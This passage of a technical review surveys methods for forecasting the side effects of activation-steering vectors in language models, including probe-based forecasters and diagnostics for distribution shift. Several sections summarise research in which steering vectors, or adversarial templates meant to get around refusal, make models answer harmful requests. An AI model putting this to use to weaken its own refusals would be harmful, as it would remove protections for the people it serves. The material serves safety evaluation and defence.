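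The measurements were fairly repeatable. The effects ranked similarly when measured on two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge model agreed closely with the first on the responses it rescored. Human ratings gave weaker support: one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviors, and agreement with the judge met the preset standard for only four.

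After correcting for the number of tests, 33% of the possible side effects were statistically significant in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B, and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. The average vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation. Some vectors make a model's responses more elaborate, which increases initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together, while others make them terse. Response length explains at most 19% of the variation, so length alone does not account for the pattern. In the two Gemma models, most of the effects on safety behaviors did not follow this pattern.

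### Pairs with opposite signs

Sometimes steering toward A increases B, but steering toward B decreases A, as in the two-dimensional example earlier. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B). A stricter test of each pair confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of the 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

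A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity makes the same prediction about whether steering behavior A will damage behavior B as about whether steering B will damage A. If only one of these effects occurs, the measure must get exactly one of the two wrong.

Pairs with opposite signs explain only a small part of why cosine similarity predicts side effects badly. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, the resulting errors make up only 13% of all effects, and cosine similarity could still be right about the other 87%. Raw cosine similarity explained only 1% to 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviors left out of the fit. In the two Gemma models, correcting for the vectors' tendency to point in broadly the same direction raised this to 22% and 23%. In Qwen2.5-7B, no corrected version did better than the raw 19%. Choosing the right version for a model therefore required measuring its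 side effects first.

### How the forecaster works

Ong and colleagues' forecaster treats the steered and measured behaviors differently. It represents the steered behavior by its vector and the measured behavior by a probe. Building it takes three steps:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses from the model. Record the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score each response on all 67 behaviors.
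2. For each behavior, fit a linear probe r that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

The forecast for the effect of steering A on behavior B is then

forecast(A→B) = ⟨W v_A, r_B⟩

W v_A estimates the change that adding v_A causes at the later layer. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive if that change points toward higher scores for B and negative if it points toward lower ones.

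For example, suppose v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and W adds half of the first coordinate to the second. Then W v_A = (1, 0.5) and W v_B = (0, 1). If the probes are r_A = (1, −0.4) and r_B = (−0.2, 1), steering toward A should raise B by −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and steering toward B should lower A by 0.4. The cosine similarity of v_A and v_B is zero, so it predicts neither effect. The dot product of v_A and r_B, without W, is −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

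The forecast is closely related to the first-order effect g_B·v_A. It can be written as v_A·(Wᵀr_B), with Wᵀr_B in place of the average gradient g_B. The gradient describes how the model responds to changes in its activations, whereas W and r_B only describe which activations and scores occur together in ordinary text, and steering may break those patterns. However, the forecast also works for qualities such as empathy, where a judge has to read the whole reply and there is no simple output score with a gradient.

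### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecaster on each vector as if it were new. They ranked the measured behaviors from the largest predicted increase to the largest predicted decrease and compared this ranking with the actual one. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
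| Corrected cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reliability of the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecaster did better than cosine similarity but fell far short of the limit set by the reliability of the measurements. It ordered 58% to 62% of pairs of measured behaviors correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When tested on new measured behaviors rather than new vectors, its correlations were 0.27 to 0.37, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for raw cosine similarity.

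These scores cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviors, the correlations for new vectors were 0.22 to 0.30. The results also depend on a limit on the size of W's entries. Ong and colleagues chose this limit using the measured side effects of other behaviors, which a developer starting from nothing would not have. With a fixed limit, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35.

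For the strongest tenth of its predictions, the forecaster got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But raw cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own strongest predictions, and the differences between the two methods were within the noise. The forecaster has clearer advantages in ranking and in covering behaviors that have no working vector.

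The strongest tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of actual side effects. For the large effects that were included, the predicted sign was right 90% to 97% of the time. A developer could therefore mostly trust the predicted direction when a strongly flagged behavior does change a lot, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that a behavior won't change.

### Predicting the size of a side effect

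The size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is measured than on which vector is used. The behavior explains 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the vector explains only 5% to 15%. Some behaviors, such as initiative and giving examples, are easy to change with many different vectors.

A simple list of the behaviors that other vectors changed most identifies large effects better than the forecaster does. Of the five behaviors the list ranked highest for each new vector, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecaster. But making the list requires first steering the same model with many other vectors.

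The forecaster can also rank vectors by their total side effects, using the length of W v. This ranking had correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the measured totals. These correlations partly reflect differences in the strengths used for each vector. After adjusting for strength, they were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero.

Most of the forecaster's error comes from the probes rather than from W. Replacing W v with the actual change in activations, which requires steering the model, clearly improved the ranking only in Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the probes with ones fitted to measured side effects raised the correlations to 0.65–0.70, even for vectors left out of the fit. The change in activations a few layers later therefore contains much of the information needed to predict side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text extract it poorly.

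### Forecasts for sparse-autoencoder features

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* provides separate evidence that some side effects are predictable. It tests 300 features in each of four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. The features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into parts. The paper measures how many other features change when the model is steered with a feature, and how stable that feature is, meaning whether it pushes the output in a consistent direction across contexts.

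The predictors were statistics computed before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction aligns with its neighbors' and how strongly the feature directly affects the output scores. For features left out of the fit, predictions correlated at 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of other features that changed, and at 0.40 to 0.59 with one measure of stability. These correlations are higher than Ong and colleagues' but are not directly comparable, because the outcomes differ and the formulas were fitted to the measured effects of steering other features in the same model.

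The most useful predictor and the benefit of choosing features with good forecasts both varied from model to model. In Llama-3.1-8B, features with good forecasts disturbed about a quarter fewer other features on new passages, relative to the size of their effect, than features with bad forecasts, but they were no more stable. In Pythia-70M, features with good forecasts were more stable but did not clearly disturb fewer features. All the text came from Wikipedia, so even the successes provide little evidence about a change as large as moving from chat to an agent.

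### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict lost safety?

If a vector points partly against the refusal direction, adding it should make a model refuse less. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this in March 2026 with nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, self-awareness and openness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measured how often each steered model answered 100 harmful requests, both worded plainly and placed in two simple templates designed to get around refusal.

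In five of six models, the overlap between a vector and the refusal direction correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on answering harmful requests under one template. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15. With plain requests, the correlations were −0.78 to −0.96 in all six models. A negative correlation is expected because a vector that points toward refusal should make harmful answers less common.

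To test whether the overlap causes the change, the audit removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in harmful answers by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average change under the same template fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

The refusal component is therefore only part of the cause, though the near-perfect correlations make it look like more. If it were the whole cause, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the change. In these nine vectors, overlap with the refusal direction probably correlates with other components that also affect safety. The version published in July attributes the effect to overlap with a refusal "subspace", which can have several dimensions.

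Ong and colleagues found no such relationship when they compared each vector's overlap with refusal to its measured effect on refusal. A useful warning sign would give a positive correlation, but the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. Their uncertainty ranges include zero but exclude anything above 0.19, so even a moderate positive relationship is unlikely in their data.

The two studies differ in almost every part of the test:

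| | *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors per model | 9, from multiple-choice questions about traits | 46 to 51, from prompts that express or suppress a behavior |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless requests | Apparently their own vector for strict refusal |
| Largest strength | 1.5 times the raw difference of means | The highest at which all sampled text stayed coherent |
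| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, plain and with two templates | 96 prompts, of which 16 are borderline-harmful |
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests answered | Judged strictness of refusal |

The prompts are probably an important difference between the studies. A model has little reason to refuse most of Ong and colleagues' prompts, so a vector that weakens refusal has little refusal to reduce. Averaging over all six prompt sets also adds noise that could hide a relationship on the borderline requests. Adversarial templates cannot fully explain the difference in results, because the audit also found strong correlations with plain harmful requests. The vectors matter too, since a correlation across nine traits may not hold across dozens of everyday qualities. Neither study tested its vectors on the other's prompts.

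Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show how much the choice of test prompts can matter. They used five methods to steer four models to stop refusing harmless requests, and included examples of proper refusal in the source data. Safety scores on plain harmful requests changed little in most cases, but when they added adversarial text to the requests, scores fell with every method in every model. With a difference-of-means vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by 4 percentage points on plain requests and by 28 on adversarial ones. In the Qwen2.5-7B layer they examined, the adversarial text moved the representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, which may be why a vector for answering harmless requests affected them too.

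A steering vector can have almost no measured effect on refusal in ordinary use and still remove much of a model's resistance to attack. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even steering in random directions can make models comply with some harmful requests.

### Finding the component that weakens safety

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by the audit's first author and a colleague, suggests that the standard refusal direction is often the wrong one to check. Li and Kasneci searched for a single direction whose removal from a steering vector would best restore refusal, while keeping nearly all of the vector's intended effect and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests answered, over three steered behaviors and several kinds of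 attack.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard direction eliminated 13% of the added harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of them in Llama. With it removed, the Qwen models gave fewer harmful answers than they did without steering, because the search also rewarded extra refusal. Removing the learned direction also helped against three types of attack that the search had not used.

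The first-order account explains how this can happen. Suppose the gradient of refusal is (1, 1), the standard refusal direction is (1, 0), and a steering vector is (−0.5, −0.5). The vector lowers refusal by 1. Removing its component along the standard direction leaves (0, −0.5), which still lowers refusal by 0.5. Removing its component along the gradient would leave no first-order effect. Refusal can be detected in the activations along the standard direction, but as with truth, that need not be the direction that changes it most.

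A vector that points strongly against the refusal direction deserves extra testing, but low overlap with that direction is not evidence that a vector is safe. Li and Kasneci's direction can be used to repair a vector but not to forecast its side effects, because finding the direction requires running the steered model on harmful prompts.

### What the forecaster misses

The forecaster cannot predict when steering will make the text collapse, because its predicted effect grows in proportion to steering strength without limit. Ong and colleagues also excluded collapse from the data by choosing, for each vector, the widest range of strengths at which every sampled response passed a check for degenerate text. Like the filter in SteeringSafety, this leaves out the most disruptive settings. They found these ranges by steering the model, and a developer with a new vector would have to do the same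 to learn where the forecast applies.

Even within that range, the forecast only ranks the side effects and predicts their signs, so a developer cannot use it to distinguish a 0.1-point drop in refusal from a full-point drop. It also does worse on four core safety behaviors, where a mistake would be most serious, with rank correlations of 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are noisy because each ranking covers only four behaviors.

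The formula's largest gap is that it cannot predict how side effects vary with context. Each measured effect is an average over the six prompt sets, and the formula has no term for the prompt. It would therefore give the same forecast for Buchan's vector against flattery under the casual prompt, where true statements lost little support, and the neutral one, where they lost much more. The data are of little use for correcting this. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's average effect and found that the remaining differences between prompt sets correlated at only 0.28 when they repeated the measurement on other prompts.

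They also trained the forecaster on text from up to 55 contexts instead of six, holding the total amount of text constant, which raised the correlations by at most 0.018. But they tested it on the same six prompt sets, which were also in the training text, so it has not been tested on a new context. A developer could refit W and the probes on unsteered responses from the target context, which would require a judge but no steering. Whether this would predict how side effects change between contexts is untested.

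## Measures taken from the vector and its source data

Ong and colleagues' forecaster needs more than a thousand unsteered responses and a judge model to score them. A developer already has the vector and the examples used to build it, so predicting damage from those would take less work. Several such measures predict which vectors work in their source context. None can predict in which target contexts a vector will damage behavior, because each measure gives the vector the same score for every target.

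### Agreement among the source examples

A difference-of-means vector is an average over pairs of examples, and an average can hide disagreement. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured that disagreement. For each pair i, let Δᵢ be the activation for the answer that shows the behavior minus the activation for the answer that lacks it. The vector v is the average of these differences, and

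directional agreement = average over pairs of cos(Δᵢ, v)

Suppose behavior X has four pairs, with differences (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), while behavior Y has (5, 0), (−1, 0), (2, 4) and (2, −4). Both sets average to (2, 0), so the two vectors are identical. But the agreement is 0.95 for X and 0.22 for Y, where one difference points opposite to the vector.

Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had also studied. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions from the same dataset. Steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals, and both relationships were statistically significant.

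Agreement is related to effect size partly through the vector's length. Differences that disagree cancel out, so their average is shorter. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that individual differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, those ratios would correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Braun added the vectors at their raw length, so vectors with high agreement also changed the activations more. The share of reversed answers is better evidence than effect size, because lengthening a vector does not change the sign of its first-order effect.

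Using few pairs can also inflate agreement, as can the wording of the source prompts. With n pairs, even unrelated directions have an agreement of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. The thesis compares seven ways of writing the prompts, some of which add an instruction to show or avoid the behavior. When the prompts included an instruction but no answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were usually enough to give a stable vector, but these vectors steered no better than the others. The instruction probably adds a similar shift to every pair, whether or not that shift affects the answer. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only between vectors built in the same way.

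### Separation along the vector

Braun and colleagues' second measure is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the vector. They project each activation onto the vector's direction, which gives one number per example, and compute

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

If the means are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. For bell-shaped groups, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 2% of examples in the first case and 31% in the second.

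In the same 36 datasets, a higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. Because d′ rose with directional agreement, the two measures are not independent warnings.

A developer has to measure separation along the steering vector itself. For the thesis, Braun also trained classifiers on 500 positive and 500 negative examples per dataset. The classifiers found directions along which the two groups overlapped little or not at all, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This is unsurprising, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

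*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relationship between steering and separation, the gap between positive and negative examples. The study tested 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B, including writing in capital letters, manipulation, and impersonating Marie Curie, and used a judge model to score the responses for each trait. Separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score and a rank correlation of −0.122, neither distinguishable from zero.

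This is only weak evidence against d′, because Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a d′ of 1, while a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, so the vector with the larger gap can have the lower d′. Noise also widens the gap. When Bas and Novak added source examples, the gap shrank but steering improved. They also describe the gap inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. Their outcome was the final trait score, which includes the level of the trait the model would have shown without steering.

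The type of behavior better predicted how well steering worked. Steered responses scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits and 71.3 for misaligned behaviors such as deception, about the same as with prompting. For public figures they scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge.

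### Reading activations through the output layer

A model's last step turns the final activation into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which token scores highest. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the accuracy of this readout at a layer to forecast steering success. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score, and computing it requires no training.

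Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia and solid or liquid, on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each concept, he built difference-of-means vectors toward one answer and recorded the largest rise in that answer's probability at any layer. The rank correlation between this rise and the best readout accuracy was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the readout was 41% accurate for continents, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 20 percentage points. For the ancient-or-modern concept, both figures were zero.

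Concepts like the last one account for much of the correlation in the weaker cases. Among concepts with a readout accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The 24 concepts also had matching formats and similar numbers of examples. Across question types that differed in these respects, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. A developer comparing a refusal vector with an honesty vector faces a situation more like this second one.

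The readout also helped to choose a layer for steering. For four of five question types in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the most accurate readout achieved more than 99% of the effect of steering at the best layer. A trained probe was a poor guide, because it was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

Two of the forecast's misses have clear explanations. For even or odd numbers, the readout was fairly accurate, but the vector did not point toward the target word. When the vector was read through the output layer, "odd" ranked below 13,000th among all tokens. For gender, the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase.

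Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa used the separation between 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts instead. Across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this separation correlated at 0.945 with the effect of subtracting the refusal vector. Subtracting the vector at the first layer did not change the sample responses, while at layer 13, where separation was perfect, the model complied with harmful requests. The evidence is modest because it comes from one small model and both quantities rise with depth. Even where separation was perfect, subtracting the vector at four times the strength that had worked made the text degenerate into repetition.

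Vector length was a better predictor of damage. Billa measured how much steering changed the output on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts and question types in Gemma-2-2B, the size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the vector's length. Billa added the vectors at their raw length, so the result mostly confirms that larger pushes do more damage. Comparing lengths is still useful before applying one multiplier to several vectors.

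### Vectors that work although the readout shows nothing

Nadaf found that steering often works even where the readout fails, but had instead expected the readout to fail wherever steering failed. The test used the same function vectors as the experiments on rewording prompts, with 12 tasks and six models. Steering counted as a success if average accuracy exceeded 10%. The readout counted as a success if, at some layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of prompts.

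| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readout finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Readout finds nothing | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked in 95% of the cases where the readout found the answer and in 91% of those where it found nothing, so a blank readout was a poor predictor of failure. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector for naming capital cities reached 88% accuracy, but the readout never found the answer for more than 5.6% of prompts. A small neural network trained to decode the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

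Billa's vectors push toward one fixed answer, such as "Asia", and work best in late layers, where the model does little further processing. Nadaf studied function vectors, for which the right answer varies by prompt. These work best in early layers, which leaves 20 or more layers to compute the answer. Even function vectors with over 90% accuracy gave meaningless tokens when Nadaf read them through the output layer. Refusal and honesty vectors also change whole responses and often act well before the last layers, so getting meaningless tokens from one is not a good reason to reject it.

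Nadaf's scoring may exaggerate the gap. The readout covers only the next token, while a steered response counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first few tokens. The 10% threshold is also low, because the scores include what the model can do without a vector.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, and researchers can steer with any one of them. They can use the dictionary to measure how many other features are close to that one before running the model.

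In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether crowding predicts how strongly a feature must be steered to increase refusal. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbors. For each feature, they found the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points.

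Crowded features usually needed less strength to reach the threshold. Among features that reached it, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma-2-2B. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at about −0.2, and absent in Qwen3-8B. Crowding also did not predict the required strength at the deepest layer of Gemma-2-2B, where many of the tested strengths made the output collapse.

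The likely reason is that adding one feature also partly adds its neighbors. The neighbors of easily steered features were more than three times as closely aligned with refusal as those of hard-to-steer features. How often features were active together was not a reliable predictor.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* reports that crowding was the best single predictor of how many other features changed in GPT-2-small, with a correlation of 0.47. Steering a more crowded feature tended to change more of the others. A crowded feature may therefore need less strength to steer but affect more of the other features. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unknown which tendency matters more for refusal features.

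In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was instead the size of a feature's direct effect on the output scores, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest predictor was the length of the direction that detects the feature, but it predicted how consistent the steering effect was.

Only the general procedure carried over between models. In all four models, a formula fitted to several predictors did better than one based on how often or how strongly a feature was active, though the margin was smallest in Gemma. Even within Llama, switching to a dictionary four times as large changed the benefit from fewer disturbed features to a more consistent effect.

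### Why a good score does not guarantee transfer

Buchan's vector against flattery did much more damage to true statements under a neutral prompt than under a casual one, but any measure taken only from the vector and its source examples would have been the same for both.

Under the first-order account, a vector with an excellent score can still fail. The vector (2, 0) for behavior X had an agreement of 0.95. In a target context where the average gradient is (1, 0), its effect is 2 per unit of strength. Where the average gradient is (−0.5, 1), the effect reverses to −1 per unit.

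The evidence for these measures also comes from conditions close to the source. Braun and colleagues tested each vector on questions from its own dataset, and Billa tested each concept on its own prompts. Accuracy after steering on the source prompts has the best record of the source-side measures for predicting transfer, and it predicted Nadaf's results on new wordings well. But it requires steering the model and, like the other measures, gives one score for all targets.

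### Failures that the source data can reveal

A developer can check whether a vector is mostly noise by splitting the source pairs in half, building a vector from each half and comparing the two. If the two vectors point in very different directions, the developer needs more examples or a better contrast. In Braun's thesis, most vectors built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector built from 500 pairs, and vectors for steerable behaviors generally stabilized with fewer pairs.

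Source data can also reveal that a vector encodes the answer's letter. Suppose each difference has a behavior part of length 1 and a perpendicular letter part of length 3. If the target answer is always A, every difference is (1, 3), so the agreement is a perfect 1 even though the vector mostly encodes the letter. If the target is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which contains only the behavior, yet the agreement drops to 0.32. Agreement can therefore be high because of a flaw in the data and drop when the flaw is fixed.

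Building one vector from the A pairs and another from the B pairs removes the ambiguity. In this example, their cosine similarity is −0.8, which shows that the letter dominates the individual differences. None of these studies tested this check, but it follows from the arithmetic. It would also work for anything else that varies within the source data, such as question length or language. It cannot reveal dependence on something that never varies in that data. For example, if every source prompt is a single question in a chat, comparing those prompts cannot show how the vector will behave in an agent.

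## Tests of distance and overlap measures as warnings

A warning about a target context has to use data from that context. Shift diagnostics do this without target labels, by measuring how far apart the activations from two contexts are or how much they overlap. One diagnostic closely tracked the errors of probes in image models. Another was almost useless for detecting unsafe output from a language model, and a third had a modest correlation with how well steering transferred between robot tasks. None of these studies used a diagnostic to predict how a refusal or honesty vector would behave in a new context.

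### Four diagnostics

The proxy A-distance can be computed on activations by training a classifier to tell source activations from target ones. The distance grows as the classifier becomes more accurate, up to a maximum of 2. Chat and agent prompts differ in so many superficial ways that a classifier could probably separate their activations perfectly. The distance would then be close to 2 for almost any pair of formats, so it could not be used to rank the pairs.

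Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the two sets. For a similarity function k,

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

where s and s′ are source activations and t and t′ are target activations. The result depends heavily on k. Suppose the source activations are −1 and 1 and the target activations are −3 and 3. If k multiplies the two numbers, the formula compares only the averages, which are both zero, so the MMD is zero. If k(x, y) is exp(−(x − y)²/2), which falls quickly with distance, MMD² is 0.93. If k falls 100 times more slowly with distance, MMD² is practically zero again.

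Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual one activation is for the source:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

μ is the average source activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much source activations vary in each direction. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. If the source has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, the target's average is 3 source standard deviations from the source's average, but the source's average is only 1 target standard deviation from the target's. Despite its name, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity that Ying and colleagues used gives more weight to directions with high variance, whereas D gives them less.

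Subspace containment compares the main directions in which activations vary. If P_A and P_B are matrices that project onto the main directions of contexts A and B,

containment of A in B = tr(P_A P_B) / tr(P_A)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose activations in A vary only along the first coordinate, while those in B vary along the first three. Then tr(P_A P_B) is 1, tr(P_A) is 1 and tr(P_B) is 3, so the containment of A in B is 1 and that of B in A is 1/3. A symmetric version, which divides by √(tr(P_A) × tr(P_B)), gives 0.58 both ways. Only the directed version shows that B covers all of A's variation while A leaves out two of B's three directions.

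| Diagnostic | Same in both directions? | Data needed | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source–target classifier | Yes | Unlabeled activations from both contexts | Later layers respond differently to similar activations |
| MMD | Yes | Unlabeled activations from both contexts | A difference that the similarity function ignores |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Unlabeled source activations and at least one target activation | A harmful change at an ordinary distance from the source average |
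| Subspace containment | No, unless the subspaces have equal dimensions | Enough unlabeled activations from both contexts to find their main directions | A shift or reversal within the shared directions |

None of the four formulas includes the steering vector or its strength, so a refusal vector and an honesty vector moved between the same two contexts would get the same warning. Comparing source activations with steered target activations would partly fix this.

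### Predicting when a probe will fail

The best result for a source–target classifier comes from image models. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adapts an existing image classifier to choose a class using concepts, such as "striped", that linear probes detect in its activations. Researchers often train these probes on one collection of images and use them on another.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues tested whether the distance between two image collections predicts how much worse probes perform when moved from one to the other. They used synthetic images of colored and textured shapes in four versions: a single object, several objects that all had the concept, several objects of which at least one had it, and abstract patterns. For every pairing of versions, they estimated the HΔH-divergence with a classifier trained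 to distinguish source from target. The correlation between this divergence and the change in the probes' error was above 0.9 for the synthetic images and above 0.85 when they paired photographs of birds with a general collection of labeled images.

These conditions favored the diagnostic. What counts as stripes is the same in every version, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could assume there was no concept shift, which unlabeled data cannot reveal. There were also only 16 pairings for the synthetic images and four for the birds, including each collection paired with itself. Both the distance and the change in error are close to zero in those self-pairings, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

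The training procedure may also have produced part of the relationship. In the bird test, the examples with a concept came from the source and the examples without it came from the target, so a probe could do well in training by learning to tell source from target. This shortcut is easiest when the two look very different, and that difference would also raise the estimated divergence.

Probe errors are an imperfect guide to steering, as another of their results shows. Probes trained on groups that all shared the concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target's own directions, but were only 70% accurate on the target. Probes trained on groups with at least one such object had a similarity of 0.57 and were 89% accurate. A misplaced threshold could explain the first probes' lower accuracy, and it would not affect a steering vector. A source–target classifier is therefore more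 promising as a warning about a probe that switches steering on than about the vector itself.

### Why Mahalanobis distance missed unsafe outputs

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate how often attackers get a chat model to give unsafe answers. They passed each answer through Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to judge safety, and compressed that model's activations from 4,096 numbers to 64. They then measured each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the center of the unsafe answers. The calculation is the same as for comparing a target with a source, but this use is different and requires labeled unsafe answers.

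The distance barely separated safe answers from unsafe ones. Over five rounds of attack, the difference between the two groups' average distances ranged from −0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations. A much simpler score, an answer's position along the direction in which activations vary most, separated the groups by about 1.5 standard deviations. Estimates of the rate of unsafe answers had an average error of 56.6% when based on the distance and 2.6% when based on the simpler score.

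The main cause was noise in dimensions that hardly varied. Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so researchers add a small number to each variance to avoid dividing by almost zero. In 56 of the 64 dimensions, this added number, 0.00001, was larger than the real variance. Those dimensions received weights of about 100,000, compared with about 60 for the informative ones. A meaningless difference of 0.01 in a low-variance dimension therefore adds 10 to the squared distance, compared with 9.6 for a real difference of 0.4 in an informative dimension.

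The distance also ignores direction, so an answer beyond the unsafe center gets the same score as one equally far away on the safe side. The center was also in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if the judge's estimated probability that it was unsafe was above 0.80, but the center, which they weighted by that probability, fell among answers with probabilities of about 0.42 to 0.77. Five other weightings did not solve the problem.

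Ying and colleagues found that most of the variation in language model activations is often in a small share of the dimensions. Dropping the other dimensions before calculating the distance would remove much of the noise, but a steering vector can push activations along those dimensions, and the distance would miss that.

Wang and colleagues also report that a directed measure was better than symmetric ones at choosing among six kinds of score. The KL divergence between the scores of safe and unsafe answers, calculated in one direction, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the accuracy of the final estimates, while five symmetric measures reached at most 0.09. However, the 0.83 was calculated from the worst round of attack, and the symmetric figures from averages over rounds. The directed measure's correlation falls to 0.66 when averages are used, and the Bhattacharyya distance, which is symmetric,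 reaches 0.71 when the worst round is used. With only six scores to rank, the 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from 0 to 1, so this is very weak evidence that direction matters.

### Overlap between failures in robot tasks

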